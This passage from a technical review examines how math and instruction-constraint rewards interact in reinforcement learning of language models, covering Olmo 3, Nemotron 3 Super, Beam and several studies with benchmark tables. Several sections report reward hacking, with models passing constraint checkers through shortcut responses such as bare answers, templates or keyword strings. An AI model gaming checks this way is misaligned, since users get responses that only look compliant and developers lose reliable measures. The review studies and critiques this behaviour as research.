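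Responses to math problems get no extra reward for keeping to a word limit, and responses to constraint prompts get none for being sensible. So when a prompt doesn't reward an ability, the mixture can protect that ability only through updates on other prompts. It does not directly train the model to solve a hard problem and follow a format in the same response, which is what MathIF tests.

The team also removed GRPO's KL penalty and stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, and both changes matter for the mixture. If four of the eight responses to a constraint prompt pass, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If a judge gives half the responses to a chat prompt 0.8 and the other half 0.6, the advantages are only +0.1 and −0.1. Standard GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases. Chat prompts may therefore influence the model less than their 20% share suggests, although judge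 scores probably tie less often, so the program discards fewer chat groups.

The team chose the mixture after trial runs of 500 to 1,000 steps on separate datasets. They gave slightly more weight to math and constraints because training on those seemed most effective, but they could not test every combination.

### Scores before and after the mixed run

The 32B model has two final versions, both from the same reinforcement learning run. Olmo 3 is the model after 750 steps, and Olmo 3.1 is the model after 2,300 steps.

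| Model and stage | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 43.9 |
| 7B, DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 50.6 |
| 7B, RL | 88.2 | 41.6 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B, SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 69.1 |
| 32B, DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| 32B, RL (3.0) | 89.0 | 47.6 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| 32B, RL (3.1) | 93.8 | 68.1 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 69.1 |

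(Another table in the paper gives the 32B model's IFEval scores as 83.7 after SFT and 82.3 after DPO.)

At 7B, the mixed run raised IFEval by 12.3 points and IFBench by 13.3, which is about 40 of IFBench's 300 prompts. Repeated IFEval runs on the same model typically differ by about one point, so the IFEval gain is well beyond noise. In math, AIME 2025 rose by 1.9 points but AIME 2024 fell by 3.0. Each AIME score averages 32 attempts per problem, and repeated AIME 2024 scores usually vary by about half a point, so the drop is probably not evaluation noise. Two larger math tests improved, MATH by 2.7 points and OMEGA by 4.5, but about half of the math training prompts came from OMEGA's training set.

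The longer 32B run is the best evidence in the paper that math and constraint rewards can work together. Between 750 and 2,300 steps, IFBench rose by 20.5 points, AIME 2024 by 3.8 and AIME 2025 by 5.6. The scores were still improving when the team ran out of compute. Some of the IFBench gain may come from repeated training on constraint types that closely resemble those in the test. The run also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 chat score to 9.5 points below its level after DPO.

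### Constraint examples in the fine-tuning data

Olmo 3 Think's instruction following was not badly damaged when reinforcement learning began. About 359,000 of the 7B model's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples had checkable constraints. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the responses in these examples, and the team kept only those that passed the checkers.

Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of constraint examples in a small experiment on an older model. Fine-tuning on 100,000 reasoning examples alone gave an IFEval score of 35.7. Adding up to 100,000 constraint examples raised it to 70.4 and left the MATH score almost unchanged (74.6 to 74.5). A coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0, though several other additions to the data also lowered it. Fine-tuning can therefore prevent much of the loss on familiar constraints before reinforcement learning begins. The mixed run then improved constraint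 following further, and at 32B it did not lower either AIME score.

Ai2 used a similar mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace. Its IFBench scores rose much less than Olmo 3 Think's, from 29.3 to 32.3 at 7B and from 36.3 to 39.7 at 32B. The smaller gains fit Pyatkin and colleagues' view that reasoning helps with unfamiliar constraints. But Instruct also trained on easier prompts, and its 7B run lasted 450 steps, compared with 1,400 for 7B Think. These differences could also explain the smaller gains.

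The team also tried training the Instruct models in stages, first on math alone and then on a mixture without math. They call the results suboptimal but give no scores.

### Does mixing limit over-optimisation?

Ettinger and colleagues say that mixing constraint prompts with math, code and chat prompts can preserve chat quality. They trained the fine-tuned 7B model on constraint prompts alone and compared it with the same model trained on the mixture. In the constraint-only run, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as IFEval scores rose, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu run. The mixed run reached a similar IFEval score and kept AlpacaEval 2 scores high. Ettinger and colleagues published this comparison as curves, without a table of scores.

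The Olmo 3 paper credits the judge's reward with keeping chat responses well formed, which is a narrower claim than that training on a variety of domains itself prevents over-optimisation. The mixture includes chat prompts and a judge that rewards good chat answers, so it is not surprising that performance on a chat benchmark holds up. A run on math and constraints without chat would show whether the other domains offer any protection.

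A second set of curves shows that in math, chat and constraints, the mixed run earned less reward on its training prompts than the matching single-domain run, but its benchmark scores were similar or better. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing may have prevented "some degree of reward-hacking", since the single-domain runs gained training reward that did not carry over to the benchmarks.

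This is plausible but not the only explanation. After the same number of steps, a model in the mixed run has trained on less than a third as many constraint prompts, so it would earn a lower constraint reward even without reward hacking. The benchmarks may also miss a real difference. Many training prompts have more constraints than any IFEval prompt, so a model could get better at long lists of constraints without gaining much on IFEval. Reading a sample of the highest-reward responses from both runs would help distinguish real skill from hacking.

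The paper says that dropping the KL penalty does not lead to over-optimisation, but the constraint-only run over-optimised without the penalty. In the mixed run, the chat reward seems to partly replace the penalty.

### Mixed training from the base model

These trade-offs may differ in a model that has had no fine-tuning or preference training. In a separate experiment called RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model. They trained on math, code, constraints and chat separately, then on a mixture of all four. The math run used 13,314 problems, and the prompts for the other domains came from the Olmo 3 Think data.

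The mixed run improved in every domain but left each one "under-optimized" compared with a run trained on that domain alone. The evidence is a set of curves of reward on the training prompts, which alone cannot show how much worse the mixed model would do on a test. The team did test the math-only run on AIME, where it improved quickly over the first few hundred steps and slowly after that.

One possible cause is that the rewards conflict. An update that makes long derivations more likely might also make the model worse at keeping to a word limit, so training on each reward would partly reverse the gains from the other. The other possible cause is dilution, meaning that each domain gets less training.

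RL-Zero's published settings are 2,000 steps with 32 prompts per step, or 64,000 prompts in all. If the mixed run used the same settings and drew equally on four domains, it trained on about 16,000 prompts from each. A single-domain run would reach that number after 500 steps. The mixed run should therefore lag behind the single-domain runs at every step, even if the rewards never conflict.

Plotting each reward against the number of prompts seen in that domain would help to separate dilution from interference between domains. If the mixed and single-domain curves then coincide, dilution explains the gap, but if the mixed curve is still lower, the domains probably interfere with one another, though the runs may also differ in other ways. Ai2 later retrained the math and code models with a longer response limit and other fixes, but its list of released 3.1 models doesn't include a new mixed-domain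 model.

In the long 32B run, AIME and IFBench scores both kept rising with more training on the same mixture, which suggests dilution rather than conflict. But this is a different model with a different training history, and two rewards can conflict and still both improve, just more slowly than either would alone.

### The missing single-reward controls

Joint training has shown that one run can improve both constraint following and math, but not whether the mixed model is as good at each as a specialist would be. On IFEval, the mixed model did about as well as the model trained only on constraints, which partly answers the question, but Ettinger and colleagues do not compare these two models with a math-only model on IFBench and AIME.

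A fair control would train one model only on prompts with constraints and another only on math, both starting from the same DPO checkpoint and seeing as many prompts in their domain as the mixed model did. The 7B mixed run used about 90,000 prompts (1,400 steps of 64). If the batches followed the shares in the dataset, about 26,000 of these had constraints and another 26,000 were math problems, so each single-domain model would need roughly 400 steps. If the mixed model scored lower than these models in their own domains, that would show interference. If it scored higher, that would show that training in one domain helps another.

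A comparison with specialists trained for the full 1,400 steps would instead measure what a developer gives up by splitting a fixed budget across several skills. Both are useful, but only the earlier one isolates conflict between rewards.

### Nemotron 3 Super and the claim about regressions

NVIDIA took joint training further with a model that has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. The model's first reinforcement learning stage combines 21 environments, which are kinds of task with their own checks and rewards, including math, code, chat, safety, tool use and instruction following. Each step uses 256 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, or about 12 prompts per environment if they were split evenly.

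According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, training on all the environments at once gives stable gains, while training on a single one causes "severe regressions on other benchmarks". The paper gives no scores for this claim, so readers cannot tell which environments caused the regressions or how large they were. The claim is the team's account of its experience rather than a published ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its effect).

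Other results suggest that the harm from single-domain training varies a lot. In Nemotron-Cascade, preference training lowered IFEval scores sharply, but the later math stage did not. Results from the worst single environments therefore would not show that every staged pipeline needs replacing.

The NVIDIA team still trained software engineering in a separate stage, because its rollouts are slow and long, and followed it with a final stage of preference training. The stated aims of the final stage include better instruction following. But the preference reward model is also active throughout the joint stage, so preferences and checkable rewards shape the model together before the final stage. The reward model judges responses against written principles, which may reduce the conflict seen in Nemotron-Cascade, though the team does not isolate that effect.

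### Beam: separate teachers and a double check

The company Reflection took a different approach with Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers trained from the same checkpoint: an agentic teacher that learned coding, math and tool use, and an alignment teacher that learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. The team then merged the two into one student by on-policy distillation, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2, choosing the teacher for each response by the type of task.

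In the alignment teacher's simplest constraint environment, the team paired real user requests with generated constraints and Python checkers. They placed 70% of the constraints in the developer's message, which sets rules for an application, and the rest in the user's message. A response earns a reward of 1 only if it passes the checker and a judge finds that it genuinely addresses the request. The team added the judge because a model trained with the checker alone learned to pass it without doing the task.

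Pyatkin and colleagues' combined reward could still reinforce a string of keywords when no better answer passed the check. With Beam's gate, such a string gets a reward of 0, the same as a failed response, if the judge detects it.

Other prompts have many soft constraints, and a judge assesses about 22 criteria per prompt on average. A response earns a reward only if it meets all the required criteria. If a model met each of 22 criteria 95% of the time, independently, it would earn the reward on about a third of its attempts. At 80% per criterion, it would succeed less than 1% of the time and rarely get a signal to learn from. Still, the team found that this rule produced fully correct responses more often than averaging the criteria did. A third environment tests whether the model remembers, activates or replaces instructions as a conversation continues.

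The team reports "gains of 24.7%" on IFBench over the course of reinforcement learning but doesn't state whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The finished Beam model, the merged student, scores 79.6. The alignment teacher's final score may differ, but if it was about the same, a gain of 24.7 points would mean the teacher started at 54.9. A relative gain of 24.7% would mean it started at 63.8 and improved by only 15.8 points. Either improvement would be well beyond noise on 300 prompts.

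The gain also reflects the alignment teacher's whole run, which included rewards for safety, factual accuracy and helpfulness as well as constraints, so it does not isolate what the constraint checkers contributed. It provides little evidence about the trade-off with math, because the math specialist was a separate model. Comparing the merged student with the agentic teacher on math and with the alignment teacher on IFBench would test whether distillation preserved both abilities.

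## Math rewards and constraint rewards tested in both orders

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, published at the end of July 2026, Shaohang Wei and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, trained copies of two models on math alone, on constraints alone, and on one after the other. Neither the Olmo 3 team nor NVIDIA published this basic control for its larger models. Wei and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model trained on one reward can still learn from the other, which its benchmark scores may not show.

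### The models, the rewards and the tests

Wei and colleagues started from two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained one copy of each with Math-RLVR on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another copy of each with IF-RLVR on prompts containing up to five of Pyatkin and colleagues' 29 IFTrain constraints, rewarding a response only if it met every constraint in its prompt. Each copy could then continue training on the other reward.

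The main tests use 32 rollouts per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The reported metrics are pass@1, the average success rate of one rollout, and best@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 succeeds. Prompts fall into three groups: all-wrong (no rollout succeeds), all-correct (every rollout succeeds) and mixed.

Each training setting was run once, with a single random seed. Sampling 32 rollouts shows how much one trained model's responses vary, but not how much results would vary between training runs. The math tests are also small. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the third test has 128 problems from MATH.

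### Why a rare success cannot be reinforced

GRPO can only reinforce a response that the model has actually produced. If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

The chance that at least one of 32 rollouts is correct is about 97% when p, the chance that a single rollout is correct, is 10%. It falls to 28% when p is 1% and 3% when p is 0.1%. At 0.1%, the model can still produce a correct response, but all 32 rollouts usually earn zero, so the prompt gives no training signal.

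Wei and colleagues define a model's "effective rewardable support" as the successes it can still reach within a fixed number of rollouts, and "support reshaping" as a change in this set. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, support reshaping concerns a skill the model has yet to train on. Training on the first task may make successes on the second so rare that the second round has nothing to reinforce.

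### Math training raises pass@1 and lowers best@32

After Math-RLVR, both models met constraints more often on an average attempt but succeeded at least once on fewer prompts. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | pass@1 | best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
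| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Both changes can happen at once because pass@1 counts successful rollouts and best@32 counts prompts. Suppose a test has ten prompts, and the model passes each of them on 40% of its attempts. Math training then makes it perfect on two prompts and hopeless on one:

| Prompts | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | 40% | 40% |
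| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| Average (pass@1) | 40% | 48% |
| At least one success in 32 (best@32) | 100% | 90% |

The real models changed in a similar way, with mixed prompts moving towards both extremes. Qwen3-8B-Base fell 9.8 points on IFEval, or about 53 of the 541 prompts, which is well beyond sampling noise. The smallest fall, on IFBench, was about 11 of 300 prompts.

The rise in pass@1 suggests that math training doesn't simply destroy instruction following. Users normally get one response, and on these two benchmarks it was more likely to comply after math training than before. Fu and colleagues found a decrease when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with math rewards, but its hard accuracy fell by less than two points, and they tested it on math problems with constraints attached. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a mixed result with another base model, whose IFEval score fell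 from 46.0 to 43.3 after math training while its IFBench score rose from 14.4 to 17.1. In base models, the effect of math training on average constraint satisfaction seems small and inconsistent in direction.

The fall in best@32 is more consistent, but some of the lost successes may have been shortcuts, which pass the checkers with very short text, a template or placeholders. Wei and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge responses to a set of constraint prompts, and it classed 4.5% of the base model's responses as shortcuts. At that rate, 32 rollouts would include one or two on average. So best@32 can count a prompt as passed because of a response no user would want, and we don't know how many of the 53 lost prompts had passed only because of shortcuts.

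Researchers have debated the same kind of narrowing within math. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examines how RLVR can restrict a model to solutions it could already produce. But Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math and found that its chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in k attempts rose for every k up to 32. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that narrowing and widening both occur, at different stages of training. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the narrowing affected the task that was not rewarded. Math training also widened what the model could solve in math, cutting the share of math prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong from 20.3% to 11.7%.

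### Constraint training makes the model answer first

IF-RLVR harmed math performance much more than Math-RLVR harmed constraint following. AIME best@k fell steadily during IF-RLVR training for every tested k from 4 to 32. On a fixed set of math prompts, the share with only wrong answers rose from 20.3% to 64.1%, and almost no prompts had only correct answers by the end.

As IF-RLVR went on, the model also began fewer responses with a derivation and more with a direct answer, until direct answers dominated. Wei and colleagues classified each response by its first 64 characters, counting "To solve", "Let's" and "Step 1:" as the start of a derivation, and "Answer:", "The answer is" and a bare number as a direct answer. They checked 500 of these labels by hand, and more than 98.5% were right. Checkpoints with more direct answers tended to have lower best@32 scores on AIME.

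Skipping the derivation would plausibly hurt a model on AIME problems. These usually take many steps, and the model would have to produce the final number in a few tokens, with no intermediate results to build on.

The paper doesn't explain why constraint rewards favour direct answers, but its list of training constraints suggests a possible reason. Three of the 29 types require the model to copy a piece of text instead of answering. Several others are easier to meet in a short response, such as using no word twice, avoiding full stops, or putting every word in square brackets. For example, "Answer: 12" meets the constraint against repeating words, but a derivation that uses "the" twice fails it. A response is rewarded only if it meets every constraint, so each extra sentence adds a chance of failure without increasing the reward.

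The judge's ratings fit this account. The share of shortcut responses rose from 4.5% for the base model to 40.1% at the end of IF-RLVR. In a separate audit of responses that passed the checkers, 73.5% were shortcuts.

The drop in math performance also makes it more likely that IF-RLVR damaged Pyatkin and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B base model. That model had a low GSM8K score after IF-RLVR, but there was no earlier score to compare it with.

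### The largest change is in the first token

A model that has stopped solving problems may have lost the ability to reason, or it may have stopped starting to reason. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues took responses written by the base model and fed them, token by token, to the base model and each trained model. At every position they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average R = (P + Q)/2, this is

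$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they do not overlap. The calculation uses only each model's 64 most likely tokens. The table gives the results on AIME. "Later" covers everything from the 64th token to shortly before the end. The last column gives the base model's probability for the trained model's most likely first token.

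| Model and training | First token | Later | Ratio | Base probability of new favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, math | 0.596 | 0.031 | 19 | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, constraints | 0.595 | 0.009 | 70 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math | 0.134 | 0.014 | 10 | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, constraints | 0.680 | 0.006 | 107 | 0.4% |

The first token had the largest average divergence in all 12 combinations of model, training and benchmark. After math training, the most common first token was "Alright" or "To", which lead into a derivation. After constraint training, it was "Answer" in both models. The base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model would have started with "Answer" about once in 250 attempts.

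Such promotions were unusual. At the 10% of positions where the models differed most, the trained model's top-ranked token was already among the base model's top three between 89.3% and 99.4% of the time. Training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

The method makes the two models look more alike at later positions than they would in practice. By the 64th token of a response written by the base model, a derivation is usually under way, and the constraint-trained model only has to continue it. The comparison suggests that this model can still continue a derivation it didn't start, but can't show what the model does after its own opening, "Answer".

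*ACLArena* provides some independent support for the idea that few tokens change. It used every later checkpoint to score the same text, written by a math-trained checkpoint. Where the math-trained checkpoint had been confident, its preferred token nearly always remained the top-ranked one through training on search, online shopping and instruction following. Most changes occurred at the few positions where it had been unsure. The choice between "To" and "Answer" may be at one of these positions.

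### Forcing a different opening

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the opening of a response causes the loss in math. Without changing the weights, they set the first token or first few words of each response and let the model write the rest.

Best@32 rose for both model families on AIME and on the MATH problems when the constraint-trained models had to start their responses as the base model would, or with the start of a derivation. Each comparison used the same weights and changed only the opening, so this is the strongest evidence in the paper that constraint training left some of the models' mathematical ability intact.

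In the opposite intervention, the base models had to begin with "Answer" or a similar phrase. Qwen3-8B-Base solved fewer problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as before or better. Its developers had already specialised it in math, so it may work through a problem whatever word comes first, though Wei and colleagues don't test that explanation. Since an answer-like opening alone is not enough to cause the loss in this model, constraint training must also have changed what the model writes after such an opening.

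They also forced the same token at different positions in Qwen3-8B-Base's AIME responses. The token made derivations rarer only when it came near the start. Best@32 also varied with position, but without as clear a pattern, as might be expected with so few problems.

### Constraints first, then math

If constraint training leaves some ability intact, later math training might bring it back. Wei and colleagues continued training the constraint-trained Qwen3 model with math rewards and compared the prompt groups at the start and after 20 steps. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 128, the size of their MATH test set, so the table also gives counts. We calculated these counts and the 0.8%.

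| Math prompts | Start of math training | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All-wrong | 65.6% (84) | 50.8% (65) |
| Mixed | 33.6% (43) | 1.6% (2) |
| All-correct | 0.8% (1) | 47.7% (61) |

After 20 steps, almost no prompts produced both successful and failed responses. If the training problems behaved the same way, the program would have to sample about 64 prompts to find one it could learn from. The model had also not gone back to opening its responses with a derivation. Wei and colleagues conclude that training on constraint rewards first leaves little reward variation for math training.

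But the same numbers show that the model learned a lot of math quickly. At the start, it solved at most 44 of the 128 problems in any rollout, so its pass@1 was no higher than 34%. After 20 steps, it solved 61 problems every time, for a pass@1 of about 48%. At least 19 problems also went from no successes to some. A success that never appears can't be reinforced directly, but training on one problem can evidently raise the success rate on another, so the model may still learn to solve a prompt that starts with no successes.

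It is less clear whether the model then got stuck. Standalone math training reduced the all-wrong share to 11.7%, compared with 50.8% here, but it seems to have run for 220 steps. A fair test would run the second stage for as long. Wei and colleagues limit their conclusion to the steps they observed and do not claim the loss is permanent.

A mixed share of 1.6% also means that the model gave nearly the same result on every attempt. A higher sampling temperature might produce more varied rollouts, as in Nemotron-Cascade. An earlier constraint stage apparently did little lasting harm to math there. But unlike the base models here, that model already reasoned before answering and was trained with a preference score in its reward, which may have discouraged bare answers.

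### Math first, then constraints

In the reverse order, with math first, constraint training raised pass@1 on IFEval and IFBench but sharply lowered math performance. The earlier fall in best@32 therefore did not prevent the model from learning constraints. This suggests that the narrowing from math training was a smaller obstacle than the term "support reshaping" implies, and that the larger problem was ordinary forgetting of math.

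Wei and colleagues tried to preserve math performance by adding a KL penalty in the second stage, with β set to 0, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The weaker penalties delayed the loss in math but did not prevent it. At 0.12, the model kept most of its math performance but gained the least on constraints. No setting preserved math while matching the constraint gains of the run without a penalty. They published these results as curves, so it is hard to tell how much of each ability a developer could keep with a value in between.

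A KL penalty is a rather imprecise way to protect math performance. It applies to every constraint prompt, including those where the user wants a different response, and the second stage contains no math prompts on which the penalty could keep the model close to the reference model. *Anchored Policy Optimization* makes the related criticism that a KL penalty pushes a model to match all of the reference model's probabilities, which conflicts with the need to concentrate probability on correct responses.

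Another option is to keep some earlier prompts in the later stage. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this in a sequence of five distillation stages that ends with instruction following. Its form of replay keeps the student close to its previous version on earlier prompts. Compared with training without replay, this raised the final average by 3.8 points and math by 2.66 points, while instruction following barely changed (−0.05). The student learned from teachers rather than constraint checkers, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that replay could protect math during a constraint stage with little loss in instruction following.

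Constraint training does not always lower math scores, either. In *ACLArena*, the model trained on math, search, online shopping and finally instruction following. Its AIME 2026 score was 25.83 after math and 23.33 after search, then had its largest drop, to 6.04, after shopping. The instruction-following stage raised it to 10.21 and raised IFEval from 41.3 to 84.8. However, the math score had less room to fall by then, and the gain of about four points is only slightly more than one problem on a 30-problem test.

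Training order matters for other pairs of tasks too. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on math and science in both orders.

| Training | Math | Science |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Math, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then math | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Training on math first was better for both subjects and produced slightly higher results than either single-domain run. Wei and colleagues found no order that was better for both math and constraints. They also didn't mix the two rewards in training, which Ai2 did with Olmo 3, so their experiment can't show whether mixing would have avoided the losses.

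### Fine-tuning the opening before constraint training

Much of the damage seemed to come from the opening of the solution, so Wei and colleagues tried to fix the opening in advance by fine-tuning the base model on 50 correct math solutions. They then ran 100 steps of IF-RLVR. In two versions, which differed in the strength of the fine-tuning, all the solutions began with a derivation. Two control versions used solutions that began with the answer or in a mixture of ways.

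The gentler derivation version kept the habit of not opening with an answer longest, and stronger fine-tuning did not extend it. At step 70, only 3.3% of its AIME responses opened with an answer. It solved 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, and it met the constraints at least once in 16 attempts on 94.8% of IFEval prompts. By step 100, every response in all four versions opened with an answer.

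The step-70 checkpoint suggests that a practical approach is to watch how responses to math prompts begin and stop constraint training before the openings change. The checkpoint may be less useful than its scores imply, because best@16 on IFEval counts a model as successful if it complies at least once in 16 attempts.

The fine-tuning probably failed because the later stage trained the model only on constraint prompts, where starting with a derivation received no more reward than starting with an answer. Fifty examples could set the initial probabilities, but training on this reward could then change them.

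### Distilling from a constraint-trained teacher

They also tried on-policy distillation, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2, with a fresh copy of the base model as the student and a constraint-trained checkpoint as the teacher. They hoped that feedback on every token would transfer the skill at following constraints without the damage to math.

With the final checkpoint (step 100) as teacher, the student's average success rate on the MATH problems fell from 34.3% to 8.8% over 50 steps, and its share of shortcut responses rose from 4.5% to 18.8%.

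The student did not simply copy the teacher's preferences, either. For 6,400 of the student's responses, Wei and colleagues measured how much each response's likelihood had changed from the base model under the teacher and under the student. The two changes had a rank correlation of −0.59, whereas copying would have produced a positive correlation. The responses that became more likely under the student were mostly short.

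They then trained new students for 100 steps each, with teachers taken from steps 20, 40, 60 and 80 of constraint training. The step-40 teacher's student had the best IFEval score, with 81.4% of rollouts passing. Only the step-20 teacher's student scored higher in math, but its gain of 0.93 points on 128 problems is too small to count as an improvement. It was also the only student that gave substantial responses more often than shortcuts. Repeat runs might rank the four differently.

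This is a harder test of distillation than the one in Nemotron-Cascade 2 because the only teacher was the model whose math had suffered. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, the student had a separate math teacher for math prompts. The failure shows the danger of distilling from a single specialist that has become worse at other skills, but it is weak evidence against distilling from several specialists.

### Correct and compliant in the same response

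The tests so far measure math and constraint following on different prompts, but a user may need both in one response, such as a correct solution in under 300 words. Wei and colleagues tested this on MathIF and on ReasonIF, which puts the constraint on the reasoning trace. They used separate versions of the Qwen3 model, each trained for 720 steps on one reward. For each benchmark, they sampled 16 rollouts on each of 290 prompts.

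In the table, "both" is the share of rollouts that were correct and met the constraints. The last column is the product of the first two rates, which is the expected overlap if correctness and compliance were independent. It was calculated for this report from the published averages.

| Benchmark and training | Correct | Compliant | Both | Correct × compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, base model | 0.359 | 0.250 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
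| MathIF, math | 0.472 | 0.253 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| MathIF, constraints | 0.377 | 0.431 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| ReasonIF, base model | 0.467 | 0.239 | 0.109 | 0.112 |
| ReasonIF, math | 0.522 | 0.235 | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| ReasonIF, constraints | 0.438 | 0.391 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

Wei and colleagues stress that a gain in correctness or compliance produces a smaller gain in joint success, where a response has both. On MathIF, for example, math training raised correctness by 11.3 points but joint success by only 2.4. The last column shows that this gap can arise without any special conflict between the two. Only about a quarter of responses complied, so if correctness and compliance were independent, an 11.3-point gain in correctness would add about 2.8 points to joint success. In every row, joint success is close to what it would be if the two were independent.

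If correctness and constraint satisfaction were independent, the share of responses achieving both would equal the product of their separate rates. The largest gap from that prediction is in the constraint-trained model on MathIF, where 37.7% of responses were correct and 43.1% met the constraints. The product is 16.2%, but only 14.8% did both. Among the responses that met the constraints, 34% were correct, compared with 40% of those that did not. This hints at a mild conflict between meeting the constraints and solving the problem.

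Averages over many prompts could also hide a stronger conflict. Suppose a model is correct 80% of the time and compliant 80% of the time on an easy problem, but only 20% each on a hard one. Both rates average 50%, and their product is 25%. But if correctness and compliance are independent on each problem, the joint rate is the average of 64% and 4%, or 34%. Fu and colleagues found that models break more constraints on harder problems, so we would expect the joint rate to be somewhat higher than the product of the averages. Since it isn't, correctness and compliance may interfere with each other somewhat on individual problems. Success rates for each prompt would settle this, but the paper gives only averages.

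Constraint training produced more responses that were both correct and compliant than math training did on each benchmark, because it raised compliance by much more than math training raised correctness. On MathIF, a model with the math run's correctness and the constraint run's compliance would achieve both on about 20% of responses if correctness and compliance were independent. Wei and colleagues don't report joint scores for the models that trained on both rewards in sequence, so we can't tell whether either order gets closer to that figure.

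These results also fit poorly with the collapse in the earlier runs. After 100 steps of constraint training, the Qwen3 model failed every rollout on 64% of the math prompts. The separate model, after 720 steps, was slightly more accurate on MathIF than the base model and lost only about three points on *ReasonIF*. The prompts differ, and *ReasonIF*'s prompts tell the model to write a reasoning trace, which would discourage it from answering at once. But MathIF's prompts do not, and the paper does not explain the difference. Since there was only one run of each kind, the collapse may depend on details of the training setup and not be a general result of rewarding constraints.

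## Reward designs meant to keep both abilities in a reasoning model

Wei and colleagues started from base models and never rewarded math and constraints in the same stage. Three other teams worked mostly with models that already write long reasoning traces. They kept math problems in the training data and redesigned the constraint reward, hoping to improve constraint following without weakening math ability. All three trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, among other models, which makes their results easier to compare.

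### A soft-constraint reward built from the model's own outputs

Checking soft constraints, such as tone, usually requires a judge model. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) wanted a reward for soft constraints that did not depend on a stronger model.

The training prompts come from 3,000 requests, each with up to five constraints added. Each request becomes a series of prompts, one with only the first constraint, one with the first two, and so on. This gives 13,570 prompts, roughly 2,700 for each number of constraints. The easier prompts let the model earn some reward before it can handle five constraints at once.

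The same series provides training data for a classifier that estimates the probability that a response meets a given constraint. Suppose the fourth constraint is to write in the style of a psychological evaluation. A response to the prompt with four constraints probably does so, while a response to the prompt with three, which lacks that constraint, probably doesn't. Ren and colleagues label the first response as meeting the constraint and the second as breaking it.

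Some of these labels will be wrong, since a response can happen to satisfy a constraint that wasn't in its prompt, or fail one that was. Ren and colleagues compared the method with human rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 100 when two rankings agree completely. The labels scored 94.0, but the trained classifier scored 61.2, below the 73.2 of the judge model QwQ-32B. The classifier was much faster, taking 0.3 seconds per group of responses, compared with 35.7 seconds for the judge.

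For a prompt with k constraints, the reward is the average

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

where r is 1 or 0 from a program for a hard constraint and the classifier's probability for a soft one. A response that passes a JSON check and gets 0.8 and 0.3 on two soft constraints earns 0.7. Nothing in the formula checks whether the response answers the request. The team added 4,501 math problems and 1,929 science questions, each worth 1 for a correct answer, and ran GRPO for 260 steps with no KL penalty.

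The reward needs no external model, as claimed, but other parts of the pipeline used them. GPT-4o wrote constraints for the training prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the fine-tuning examples for one of the four starting models.

The table gives results for the 7B DeepSeek distillation. IFEval scores are prompt-level loose accuracy. FOLIO tests logical reasoning, and in WritingBench a judge rates writing from 1 to 10.

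| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| FOLIO | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| Average of six reasoning and knowledge tests | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| WritingBench | 5.3 | 5.6 |

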